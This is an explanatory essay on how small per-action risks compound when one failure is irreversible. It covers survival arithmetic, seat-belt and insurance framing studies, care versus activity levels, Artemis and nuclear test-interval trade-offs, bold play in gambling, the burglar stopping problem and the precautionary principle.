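# Minimising the number and risk of actions when a single failure would be catastrophic

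## Why do small risks add up when one failure ends everything?

When an action is repeated many times and a single failure would end the activity for good, the risk across the whole series can be large even if each action is very safe. Insurers and engineers have long studied such problems, and people who worry about powerful new technologies, including advanced AI, now reason in the same way.

Driving shows how a small risk adds up through repetition. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million in the United States ended in a fatal accident and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

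### The terms

A *catastrophe*, or *ruin*, is a failure that nobody can recover from and that ends all further actions and gains. The *risk per action*, p, is the chance that one action causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The *number of actions*, n, is how many times someone takes that risk. The *total risk* is the chance that any of the n actions causes a catastrophe.

Some dangers, such as living below a dam, come with time rather than with separate actions. For these, the useful quantity is the *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, the risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) describes computing the probabilities of failure scenarios either per operation or per unit of time.

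It also matters whose catastrophe it is, since a fatal crash ends the driver's trips but not the country's. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give the examples of a gambler who loses an entire fortune and cannot return to the game, and a species that has gone extinct. They describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a level at which a process stops for good. They argue that destroying a whole system is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because only total destruction also takes away the system's future.

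Suppose a gambler makes 1,000 bets, each with a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $50. On average, the gambler wins $990 and loses $500, finishing $490 ahead. Now suppose the odds are the same, but a losing bet takes everything the gambler owns and nobody will lend them more money. The gambler's chance of getting through all 1,000 bets is about 1 in 23,000. Later winnings can't make up for a loss, because the first loss ends the betting.

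### The arithmetic

To survive a series one has to survive every action in it. The chance of surviving the first is 1 − p. Given that the first went well, the chance of surviving the second is again 1 − p, so the chance of surviving both is (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n actions the chance of survival is

(1 − p)^n

and the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. It makes no difference that the series would stop at the first catastrophe, since the formula follows only the one path on which nothing has gone wrong. Someone who plays Russian roulette three times with two bullets in six chambers, spinning the cylinder each time, survives with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%.

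For small p there is a handier form. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − …, and when p is tiny the terms after the first hardly matter. So 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), the chance of survival is about e^(−np), and the total risk is about 1 − e^(−np). With a risk per action of 1 in 10,000:

| Number of actions (n) | n × p | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
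| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When n × p is small, it nearly equals the total risk. Above about 10%, it noticeably overestimates the risk, and it eventually exceeds 100%. Later actions add less to the total because fewer series last long enough to reach them, but anyone who does reach a later action still faces the same risk p on it as on the first.

Small differences in the chance of failure per action also grow with repetition. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2010) compares a drug that has a 1% chance per year of causing a harmful side effect with one that has a 3% chance. Over ten years, the chances of suffering the side effect at least once are 10% and 26%.

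The same reasoning works when the risk changes over time, as real risks usually do. We can divide the period into slices so short that the hazard h hardly changes within any of them. The chance of surviving a slice of length t is about e^(−ht). Multiplying the survival chances of successive slices adds their exponents, so the chance of surviving the whole period depends only on H, the sum of hazard times duration over all the slices (in calculus, the integral of the hazard over time). The total risk is 1 − e^(−H).

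If a new plant has a hazard of 2% a year for its first two years, 1% for the next three and 0.2% for the five after that, the summed hazard is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08, which gives a total risk of 7.7%. Half of the summed hazard comes from the first two years. The order of good and bad years does not affect the total risk, though an early catastrophe destroys more of what would have followed. In the long run, a constant hazard pushes the total risk towards certainty, while a hazard that starts at 1% a year and halves every year never sums to more than 2%.

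All this assumes, for simplicity, that the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Slovic and colleagues state this assumption in the footnote that gives their formula. It can't be quite right for drivers, since a reckless driver is reckless on every trip. Paté-Cornell warns against taking independence for granted, because a flood or an earthquake can strike every part of a system at once.

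Someone who faces such a series can lower p by making each action safer, as a driver does by staying sober, or lower n by acting less often. They can also make the failure survivable. Later gains can then make up for a failure, so the ordinary weighing of gains against losses applies again. Taleb and colleagues argue that decision-makers who face ruin should either refuse the action or modify the options "so that ruin is not one of the possible outcomes."

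In practice the third lever often works only in part. A seat belt lets many people walk away from a crash that would have killed them, but some still die. The belt makes failure more survivable if failure means a crash, but lowers p if failure means a death.

### How people judge repeated risks

When Slovic and colleagues wrote, only a small minority of American motorists wore seat belts, although most people knew that belts worked. They attributed this to drivers thinking about one trip at a time. The danger on a single trip is too small to bother with, and each safe arrival reinforces the habit of not wearing a belt, because drivers who wore one put up with a slight inconvenience and got nothing for it.

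They had seen something similar in a 1977 game in which players managed a farm and chose whether to insure it against five natural hazards. Each hazard had the same expected loss (probability times size) and the same $500 premium. 73% of players insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, the loss that would have lost them the farm.

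So the three psychologists tried stating the risk over a lifetime of driving instead of a single trip. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper and split them at random into two groups. One group read the odds of death and injury per trip, and the other read the odds over 40,000 trips. In the per-trip group, 10% (4 of 41) expected the information to change their use of seat belts. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

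These differences are large, but the study's design doesn't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice. Along with the per-trip odds, the first group read a statement that belts were "just not necessary", while the second read that they were "quite important". The study also measured people's predictions about themselves, and the psychologists said they had no assurance that these would carry over into behaviour.

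In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) used the idea that small risks add up over many trips to make radio and television spots promoting seat belts. An announcer tells drivers that they will make more than 45,000 trips and that one in three of them will be seriously injured. The researchers assigned 285 people to eight groups, some of which instead saw a drunk-driving film, a belt film without the odds, or nothing. Several attitudes shifted, as did reported belt use. Observed belt use also rose sharply, but Schwalm and Slovic could not attribute the rise to any particular message and suspected a problem with their method of observation.

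A field test the next year was more careful about that. Waller, Li and colleagues (1983), in *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages*, invited people to three sessions at a community centre outside Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and had a parking attendant quietly note who was wearing a seat belt on the way in and out. One group heard the one-in-three message at the second session, and participants then had to telephone up to fifteen times to hear their group's message again. This was the closest thing to a fair trial the idea had received, and the researchers found no effect of any message on observed belt use in 234 usable records. The groups held only about forty people each, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and a local belt campaign had started three weeks before it.

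In January 1985 the Wall Street Journal printed an editorial by Slovic titled *Only new laws will spur seat-belt use*. Waller and colleagues cite British figures that support this view, showing that a compulsory-use law raised belt use from between 30 and 40% to 95% or more.

Some people underestimate how risk adds up and others overestimate it, although the usual claim is that everyone underestimates. McCloy and colleagues review the main experiments. In one, by Shaklee and Fischhoff in 1990, only half of the participants realised that the chance of avoiding pregnancy with a given contraceptive falls the longer one relies on it, and many of those who did realise this underestimated how fast it falls. Doyle found in 1997 that half of the people asked about contraceptives, and a quarter of those asked about natural disasters, didn't realise that the risk grows over time. But Doyle also found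 that many people multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gives too high an answer, in a few cases above 100%.

An average can hide two opposite errors. Fansher, Walls and colleagues note in *Narrative visualizations* (2025) that the average underestimate may come from one group whose estimates are far too low and another whose estimates are slightly too high. Similarly, in *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (2023), people took a web quiz about the chance of meeting someone with COVID-19 at events of different sizes. Their estimates were on average only 2.49 percentage points too low, but there were large errors in both directions. This is good evidence that people find the problem hard, but only weak evidence of a general bias.

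Researchers can also get this calculation wrong. Fansher and colleagues showed participants teaching material that gives the risk at a dinner for ten as 40% when 4% of the community is infected. That figure is 10 × 4%, but if the guests are independent, the chance that at least one is infected is 33.5%.

Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues (2005) suggest in *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk* that motives, as well as bad arithmetic, contribute to low estimates.

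Well-framed questions can help people calculate cumulative risk. McCloy and colleagues gave 37 people problems such as a village where an eye infection strikes 30% of the inhabitants each year. Everyone worked year by year, starting from 1,000 villagers. Some had questions that led them to follow only those still healthy, which meant applying the survival formula to counts of people. In the village example, 700 were still healthy after the first year, 490 after the second and 343 after the third. People given these questions got an average of 22.0 out of 24 answers right, compared with 15.4 for those whose questions kept referring to the original 1,000. Writing "30 out of every 100 people" instead of "30%" made no reliable difference.

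The best evidence that showing people a long-term risk can change their decisions comes from six online experiments in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020). A 1% yearly chance of flood is about 0.0027% a day and 26% over a thirty-year mortgage, and the experiments tested whether people decide differently depending on which figure they see. In the first experiment, 1,076 participants received $95 and then chose, in each of fifteen rounds, between paying 45 cents and running a 1% risk of losing $45. Half of them saw the 1% figure, and the other half saw the 26% chance of at least one loss in thirty plays. Seeing the larger figure raised the share who paid to avoid the risk by 11.7 percentage points, from a base of 58%. When the same choice was presented as flood insurance, the increase was 15.2 points. Neither increase faded over the rounds, even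 though participants learned after each round whether the loss had occurred.

Two features of the design limit what one can conclude from this. The sure payment equalled the expected loss, so a person who cared only about averages would have been indifferent, and the larger figure changed people's choices without correcting a mistake. The losses were also recoverable, because participants started every round with $95 again. The effect was smaller, at 5.7 points, among 1,019 people who lived in flood-prone areas. However, 72% of them chose insurance in the first round after seeing only the yearly figure, which left less room for that share to rise.

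## Is it better to make each action safer or to take fewer actions?

When each action carries a small risk, halving that risk reduces the total risk about as much as halving the number of actions. A series of 100 actions with a 1% risk each has a total risk of 63.4%. Halving the risk per action lowers the total to 39.4%, and halving the number of actions lowers it to 39.5%. When each action carries a large risk, making the actions safer is clearly better. Two actions with a 50% risk each leave a 25% chance of survival. Dropping one action raises this to 50%, while halving the risk of each raises it to 56%.

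To see why, compare one action at risk p with two actions at risk p/2. The chance of surviving the single action is 1 − p. The chance of surviving the pair is

(1 − p/2)² = 1 − p + p²/4

Two actions that each carry a risk of p/2 are slightly safer than one action that carries a risk of p. The difference is p²/4, the chance that both half-risk actions would have gone wrong. It counts in the pair's favour because a second failure does no further harm once the first has caused ruin. The difference is 6.25 percentage points at p = 50% but only 0.0025 points at p = 1%, which is too small to affect the choice.

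So in most real cases the choice depends on the drawbacks of each option, which the formula leaves out. Taking fewer actions means giving up their benefits, and making them safer takes money and time. Giving up an activity entirely also removes all of its risk, while safety measures rarely bring p down to zero.

### What each lever costs

Economists who study accident law have a model with both levers in it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes a person's level of care, such as how fast they drive, from their level of activity, such as how often they drive. Suppose someone spends x on care each time they act, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Acting n times brings a benefit b(n). The best plan maximises

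b(n) − n × (x + p(x)h)

Spending more on precautions for an action is worthwhile until the last dollar reduces expected harm by just one dollar. Adding another action is worthwhile as long as its benefit exceeds the cost of its precautions plus the expected harm that remains.

Shavell uses the model to show that a negligence rule leads people to take proper care but act too often. Under this rule, people pay for accidents only if they were careless, so a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes. Courts rarely correct this because they would struggle to work out how often someone should have driven, or even how often they did. If injurers had to pay for every accident, careless or not, they would take proper care and act only as often as they should. That remedy would not work for a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay.

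The model also requires a dollar value for the harm, and people may never agree on one for a catastrophe. But we can compare making actions safer with taking fewer of them without that value, because the total risk depends only on the summed hazard, which is about n × p for small risks. Each dollar, whether spent on safety or given up in benefit by cancelling actions, should go where it removes the most summed hazard. Suppose the next dollar spent on safety removes more hazard than the next dollar of benefit given up. Then spending one more dollar on safety and restoring a dollar's worth of actions lowers the risk at the same total cost. Such swaps keep lowering the risk until both methods remove the same amount of hazard per dollar, or until one of them can go no further.

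In Shavell's notation, another dollar of care on one action removes −p′(x) of hazard, where p′ is the slope of p. Cancelling an action removes p(x) and costs b′(n) − x, the lost benefit minus the care no longer needed. At the best mix

−p′(x) = p(x) / (b′(n) − x)

Shavell's two rules satisfy this equation, with both sides equal to 1/h. The value placed on the harm, h, matters only for deciding how much risk to remove in total.

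Suppose a laboratory plans 100 experiments, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. The summed hazard is 0.1, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5%. Sixty of the experiments are worth $50,000 each and the other forty $5,000 each. Extra supervision costs $1,000 per experiment and halves the risk. Remote handling costs another $4,000 per experiment and halves it again.

Supervision removes hazard at a rate of 0.5 per million dollars, while cancelling minor experiments removes only 0.2 per million. The laboratory should therefore start with supervision. After that, cancelling a minor experiment removes 0.0005 for a net cost of $4,000, since that experiment no longer needs supervising. Remote handling costs the same and removes only half as much. So the laboratory should next cancel the forty minor experiments. The whole plan costs $260,000, counting lost benefits, and it does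 better than using either lever alone:

| Use of up to $260,000 | Summed hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only: supervise all 100, add remote handling for 40 | 0.040 | 3.9% |
| Fewer only: cancel the 40 minor experiments and one valuable one | 0.059 | 5.7% |
| Both: supervise the 60 valuable experiments, cancel the other 40 | 0.030 | 3.0% |

If the laboratory had more to spend, it should buy remote handling for the remaining sixty. Cancelling one of those would cost $49,000.

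The answer changes if a safety measure has a single up-front cost, as a redesign does. A redesign that halves a 1 in 1,000 risk removes 0.05 of summed hazard over 100 actions, but only 0.005 over ten. Redesign therefore suits things people do often, while for things they do rarely it may be cheaper not to do them.

Spending each dollar where it immediately removes the most hazard works only if each dollar removes less hazard than the one before. Todinov (2013), in *New algorithms for optimal reduction of technical risk*, points out that this condition often fails. A company that installs a new computer system to prevent erroneous transactions may see more errors until its staff get used to the system. A planner who considered only the effect of the next dollar would never buy it. In such cases planners have to compare whole plans, and Todinov gives an algorithm for doing so.

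### When the levers conflict

So far each lever has left the other alone. In practice, pulling one can push the other the wrong way.

People who act less often may pack more into each action. NASA originally planned to return astronauts to the Moon in three Artemis launches: a test without a crew, a crewed flight around the Moon, and a landing. In February 2026 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel judged the landing mission, Artemis III, to be high-risk. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*, the panel objected to a "stacking of firsts". The mission would have depended on the first operational use of SpaceX's lander, the lander's first refuelling in space, the first use of new spacesuits, the first landing at the lunar south pole and the first docking of capsule and lander in lunar orbit.

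Two days after the panel's report, NASA (2026) added a flight. It made Artemis III a test in Earth orbit, where the crew will try to dock with one or both of the landers its contractors are building, and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028. Associate Administrator Amit Kshatriya said that every flight should move the programme forward without "unnecessary risk". In October, officials said the new mission was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026).

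An extra flight is worthwhile only if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose the landing has a risk q, and a test flight with a risk t would lower it to r. The test flight is worth flying if (1 − t)(1 − r) is greater than 1 − q, which for small risks means that q − r must be greater than t. A test flight with a 1% risk therefore has to reduce the risk of the landing by more than about one percentage point. The benefit comes from fixing faults between flights and trying the first docking close to Earth, not from merely spreading the same steps over more flights.

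People can also lose their skills when they act rarely. The first two Artemis launches were more than three years apart, and NASA expected a similar gap before the third. In SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program* (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, says that launch teams can't keep up their skills and "muscle memory" at that pace. Wayne Hale, a former manager of the Space Shuttle programme, agrees that regular flights keep the launch and mission-control teams in practice. NASA now wants to launch every ten months, and Scientific American reported Isaacman as saying the agency was confident this would reduce risk.

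That is plausible, but neither Isaacman nor Hale quantified the effect, and Isaacman also wanted to fly more often to keep ahead of foreign competitors. Launching every ten months instead of every three years means 3.6 times as many launches in the same period, so the risk per launch would have to fall by more than 72% for the total risk over that period to fall. If NASA had a fixed number of launches to make, however, any improvement from practice would lower the total risk.

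Safety checks can themselves be dangerous. Nuclear engineers have analysed this risk for main steam isolation valves, which can close the pipes that carry steam from a reactor. Operators test these valves from time to time because one may fail without anyone noticing, but a mistake during a test can disturb a running reactor. *Including test errors in evaluating surveillance test intervals*, a conference paper, covers two side effects of testing: unplanned shutdowns and equipment wear.

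*Research Information Letter*, a memo from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office, describes the trade-off at one plant for test intervals from one week to six months (Beckjord, 1994). The risk was lowest with a test about every two months, and waiting slightly longer made little difference. Engineers had recommended three months based on judgement alone.

A simple model explains why there is a best interval between tests. If faults appear at a steady rate, each goes unnoticed for half the interval T on average, so the yearly risk from hidden faults is proportional to T and can be written as aT. If each test adds a fixed risk b, testing adds b/T per year. The total, aT + b/T, is lowest when the two parts are equal, at T = √(b/a). If the best interval is two months, testing every three months raises the total risk by about 8%, and testing every week more than quadruples it.

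The memo also describes a case where stopping was no safer than carrying on. Many plants must shut down if important equipment stays broken for too long, but a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. At one plant with three standby cooling-water lines, shutting down with some of them broken was about as risky as continuing to run. With all three broken, the safest course was to keep running and quickly repair at least one. Beckjord's office suggested that operators might have up to two days for repairs when more than one line failed, instead of the eight hours then allowed for two.

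These results come from risk models of particular plants, not from accident records, and Beckjord warns that the methods have no built-in way to handle uncertainty. The results are still good evidence that more checking, or a quicker shutdown, can raise the risk it is meant to lower.

### A few large bets or many small ones

Gamblers also have to choose between a few large risks and many small ones. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains the theory, which the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out in a book. A gambler makes even-money bets, winning each with probability w, until she either reaches a target or loses everything. In *bold play* she always bets all she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. In *timid play* she always bets one unit.

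If the game is unfavourable (w below one half), no strategy gives a gambler a better chance of reaching the target than bold play. If the game is favourable and the smallest bet is one unit, timid play is best. If the game is favourable and she can bet as little as she likes, she can bring her chance of success as close to certainty as she wants.

Take a roulette player who wants to turn 10 units into 20 by betting on red, which wins on 18 of the 38 numbers. With one bold bet the chance is 18/38, or about 47%. For unit bets, let f(x) be the chance of reaching 20 from a fortune of x. The next bet leads either to x + 1 or to x − 1, so

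f(x) = w f(x + 1) + (1 − w) f(x − 1)

Rearranging this gives

f(x + 1) − f(x) = r × (f(x) − f(x − 1)), where r = (1 − w)/w

Each extra unit of fortune therefore adds r times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it. All twenty increments together must add up to 1, because f(0) = 0 and f(20) = 1. The share that belongs to the first ten is

f(10) = (r¹⁰ − 1)/(r²⁰ − 1) = 1/(r¹⁰ + 1)

With r = 20/18, this is about 26%.

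The table gives the same calculation for other bet sizes, and for a game that favours the player by the same margin. In the last column, the game favours the player but a single loss is fatal.

| Size of each bet | Unfavourable (18/38) | Favourable (20/38) | Favourable, any loss fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| 5 units | 45% | 55% | 28% |
| 2 units | 37% | 63% | 4% |
| 1 unit | 26% | 74% | 0.16% |

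Small bets do badly at roulette because the casino keeps on average 5.3% of every stake. The bold player stakes 10 units once and loses about half a unit on average. The timid player makes about 92 one-unit bets before the game ends and loses almost five units on average.

However, the player should minimise the total amount staked at bad odds rather than the number of bets. Siegrist shows that infinitely many other strategies do exactly as well as bold play, some of them with far more bets. Since they have the same chance of success, they must also have the same average loss, and so the same average total stake. Similarly, someone facing a catastrophe should minimise the summed hazard of their actions rather than the number of actions.

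The theorem also depends on specific assumptions. In *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Schweinsberg (2018) proves that bold play can stop being optimal when the casino limits the size of a bet, and cites an earlier result by Dubins that the same can happen when the chance of winning depends on the player's fortune. The theorem also assumes that the player has to play and that finishing with 19 units is no better than finishing with nothing. A player who is free to leave can keep the 10 units.

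When any loss is fatal, many small bets lose their advantage because later wins cannot make up for an earlier loss. In the last column of the table, the player who bets one unit at a time has to win ten times in a row. Splitting an action into smaller ones helps only if it makes failure survivable or reduces the risk of each piece at least in proportion to its size. Ten pieces with a tenth of the risk each are about as dangerous as the original action, but if each piece keeps the full risk and that risk is small, the ten together are almost ten times as dangerous.

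### Does expected profit ignore the number of actions?

Todinov argues that businesses go wrong when they choose the option with the highest expected profit, because that criterion ignores how many risky activities the option contains. One of Todinov's examples is a bet with a 30% chance of winning 300 and a 70% chance of losing 90, which gives an expected profit of 27. Splitting it into three independent bets, each with the same odds and a third of the stakes, leaves the expected profit at 27 but reduces the chance of a net loss to 0.7³, or 34%, because a single win is enough to come out ahead. If each win in the smaller bets paid 99 instead of 100, their total expected profit would be 26.1, and a business maximising expected profit would choose the single bet despite its much greater chance of a loss.

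Todinov uses the same reasoning against the economist Paul Samuelson. In 1963 Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson called this a fallacy. Todinov replies that the chance of a net loss falls from 50% with one bet to 17% with ten and 0.044% with a hundred.

Todinov's figures are right, but they don't refute Samuelson's proof, which concerns someone who would refuse the bet at any level of wealth they might reach during the series. That person would refuse the hundredth bet, so a hundred bets are no better to them than ninety-nine. The same reasoning applies to the ninety-ninth bet and every earlier one, so they would refuse the whole series. A smaller chance of losing doesn't change this, because the largest possible loss has grown from 100 to 10,000.

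The criticism of expected profit has a similar problem. Todinov limits the analysis to linear utility, where each extra dollar is worth the same to the decision-maker however many they have. Such a person has no reason to prefer the three small bets to the large one. The examples are persuasive because most people mind ending up with a loss, which is a reason to look at the whole range of outcomes, as Todinov recommends. Todinov also finds that when the expected profit per bet is small, the expected loss can grow with the number of bets before it shrinks, so more bets don't always help.

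These losses are all recoverable. If they were fatal, the ranking would reverse, and a larger number of activities would be worse. In Todinov's example, the player would survive the single bet 30% of the time but the three smaller bets only 2.7% of the time, because the player would have to win all three.

People also misuse expected profit when a loss can be fatal. Todinov computes the expected profit of a series of bets by adding up the expected profit of each, which is correct as long as every bet takes place. A catastrophe prevents the remaining bets. Suppose a firm worth $500 million can take an action that earns $1 million with a probability of 99.9% and otherwise destroys the firm, along with everything it has earned. The expected profit of taking the action once is $499,000. Multiplying that by 2,000 gives an expected profit of $998 million for 2,000 actions. But the firm has only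 a 13.5% chance of surviving them all, in which case it is worth $2.5 billion. Its expected value after the series is therefore $338 million, which is $162 million less than it started with.

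## When should one stop taking a risk that still pays?

The firm in the last example lost value because it carried on for too long. Planning to stop after 499 actions instead of 2,000 would have raised its expected value from $500 million to $606 million, though with a 39% chance of destruction before it stopped. A short formula gives the best stopping point. Some writers argue, however, that nobody should use such a formula when the catastrophe would strike everyone.

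### The burglar problem

The formula comes from a problem about a burglar, which Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* credits to Haggstrom (1966). The burglar does one job after another and may retire at any time with everything he has. If the police catch him, he loses everything, including what he owned before he started, and never works again. The chance of capture, q, is the same on every job and does not depend on the size of the haul, which averages μ. He wants to retire with the largest expected fortune.

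Suppose he now has x. If he retires, he keeps x. If he does one more job and then retires, he ends up with x + μ on average if he gets away with it and nothing if he doesn't, so his expected fortune is (1 − q)(x + μ). This is greater than x as long as

x < (1 − q)μ/q

He should carry on while his fortune is below this figure and retire once he reaches it.

The derivation considers only one more job, but if that job isn't worth the risk, a longer series isn't either. Suppose he has reached the threshold and could do at most ten more jobs. His fortune can only grow while he is free, so by the tenth job he would have even more to lose, and he would refuse it. The ninth would then be the last job he might do, so he would refuse that too, and the same reasoning rules out every job back to the first. In *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of the textbook, Ferguson proves this for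 a limited number of jobs and then extends the proof to an unlimited number.

Looking only one step ahead can fail in other problems. Ferguson gives the example of someone who would receive 1 for stopping now, 0 for stopping at the next step and 2 for stopping at the step after that. A person who considered only the next step would stop at once and miss the 2. The burglar's rule is therefore safe only where the reward for stopping doesn't have to fall before it rises.

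If q is 1% and every haul is worth one unit, the threshold is 0.99/0.01 = 99 units, so a burglar who starts with nothing does 99 jobs. (A hundredth job would leave his expected fortune exactly the same.) His chance of surviving all 99 is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. He accepts a 63% chance of ruin to maximise his expected fortune, which is 36.6 units.

Safer burglaries would not help him avoid ruin:

| Risk per job | Jobs before retiring | Chance of ruin | Expected fortune |
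|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 61.3% | 3.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 63.0% | 36.6 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 63.2% | 367.7 |

When each job becomes ten times safer, the thief does about ten times as many. The risks of the individual jobs still add up to about 1, so his chance of ruin stays near 1 − 1/e, or 63%. His whole benefit from the extra safety is more loot. The same thing may happen when someone makes an activity safer and then lets people choose how often to do it.

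He could also avoid much of the danger at little cost. With a 1% risk per job, the results of various plans are:

| Planned number of jobs | Expected fortune | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.4 | 22.2% |
| 50 | 30.3 | 39.5% |
| 75 | 35.3 | 52.9% |
| 99 | 36.6 | 63.0% |
| 150 | 33.2 | 77.9% |

The last 24 jobs of the best plan add only 1.3 units to his expected fortune but ten percentage points to his chance of ruin. Expected value changes slowly near its maximum, so someone who dislikes ruin even slightly more than the formula assumes should stop well before that point.

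In *Applications*, Ferguson derives the same threshold for a person who is in no danger, but whose accumulated earnings lose 1% of their value each time they delay collecting them. To someone who maximises expected value, a 37% chance of 99 units is as good as 36.6 units for certain, but most people would prefer the certain sum. If the burglar's satisfaction grows with the square root of his fortune, so that four times the money is only twice as good, he retires at 50 units. If it grows with the logarithm of his fortune, losing everything is infinitely bad, and he never burgles if he already owns anything.

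### What is already at stake

The risk and the haul are the same on every job, yet the burglar accepts the early jobs and refuses the later ones. The only thing that has changed is how much he would lose. A burglar who starts out with some money reaches the threshold sooner:

| Starting fortune | Jobs before retiring | Chance of ruin | Expected final fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 63.0% | 36.6 |
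| 50 | 49 | 38.9% | 60.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 8.6% | 90.4 |
| 99 or more | 0 | 0% | unchanged |

A long run of successes gives the burglar a reason to stop, even if he has learned nothing new about the risk, because he now has more to lose. Money from any other source would give him the same reason. Economists advise people to ignore costs they can't recover, but that advice doesn't apply to past winnings, which he still has and could still lose.

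The formula can also be turned round to give the largest risk worth taking for a given haul:

q < μ/(x + μ)

A haul of one unit justifies a risk of up to 1% when 99 units are at stake, but only about one in a million when a million units are at stake.

The stake should include everything that ruin would take away. If the burglar values his freedom as much as 60 units of money, he should retire when he has 39 units of loot, which lowers his chance of ruin from 63% to 32%. Someone with little to lose can reasonably accept far more danger, as a dying patient may accept an operation that a healthy person should refuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied this comparison to advanced AI.

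It also matters whether one can start again. *Applications* includes a problem in which a failure wipes out all of a player's accumulated returns but lets the player carry on and build up a new fortune. Each period costs the player c, successes have probability p, and returns vary at random around an average of μ (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). Ferguson shows that the player should retire on reaching

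(μ/(1 − p)) × log(pμ/c)

With a 99% chance of success, an average return of one unit and a cost of 0.1 units per period, this comes to about 229 units. The burglar, with the same odds and average haul, should retire sooner, at 99 units, because he gets no second chance.

### The case against weighing ruin at all

Taleb and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to weigh benefits against a risk of ruin, at least when the ruin would be global. They defend a version of the *precautionary principle*. If people suspect that an action could severely harm health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must show that it is.

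Taleb and colleagues argue partly from repetition. If someone has good reason to take a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin and survives, they have just as good a reason to take it again, and with enough repetitions ruin is practically certain. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". The burglar example partly supports this. He checks every job and finds each one worthwhile, but his plan still ruins him more often than not.

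They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad. They measure a harm by how much it destroys and for how long, so permanent destruction is an infinite harm. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity. Since the possible gains are finite, none can make up for even the smallest risk of ruin.

Uncertainty strengthens the argument, because an analyst who calculates that a risk is zero may be wrong, and if the harm is infinite, even a slight chance of error is enough to forbid the action. Taleb and colleagues therefore think that people who distrust climate models should want more precaution, since a less reliable model makes disaster harder to rule out. Society also cannot wait for proof of harm, because that proof would come only with the catastrophe.

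Much of this holds even if the loss is not treated as infinite. When the whole future of humanity is at stake, x in the burglar's formula is enormous, and an ordinary benefit justifies only a tiny risk. A planner who used the formula honestly would reject nearly everything that Taleb and colleagues want to forbid. The planner would disagree with them about actions with a very small risk and a very large benefit, and about cases where every option is dangerous.

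### Does repetition make ruin certain?

Repeating a risky action forever makes ruin certain if the risk stays the same each time. If the risk shrinks, whether ruin is certain depends on how fast it shrinks.

Suppose the risks are 1/2², 1/3², 1/4² and so on, so that action k has a risk of 1/k², starting from k = 2. The chance of surviving one action is

1 − 1/k² = (k − 1)(k + 1)/k²

The chance of surviving the first three actions is

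(1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × (3 × 5)/(4 × 4)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving 5/8. Continuing to k = n leaves (n + 1)/(2n), which falls towards one half but never below it, so someone could take infinitely many such risks and still have an even chance of surviving them all.

If action k instead has a risk of 1/k, starting at k = 2, the chance of surviving it is (k − 1)/k. The chance of surviving every action up to k = n is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

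| Last action (k) | Survival if risks are 1/k² | Survival if risks are 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The risk per action shrinks towards zero in both series, but their sums differ. The risks of 1/k² never add up to more than about 0.64, while the sum of the 1/k risks grows without limit. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, if the risks are independent and each is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when their sum is finite.

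So steady improvement may not be enough. An industry that halves its risk per action every time its total number of actions doubles follows the 1/k pattern and will eventually fail unless it improves faster or stops.

Many risky actions don't belong to an endless series. A hundred actions that each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 have a total risk of about 1%. Taleb and colleagues could answer that society never takes just one such series of risks, because a rule that allows this technology will also allow the next one. That is a good reason to keep track of the total, but it doesn't show that the total has to reach 100%, since a society can decide to stop, as the burglar does.

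### Can a loss be infinite?

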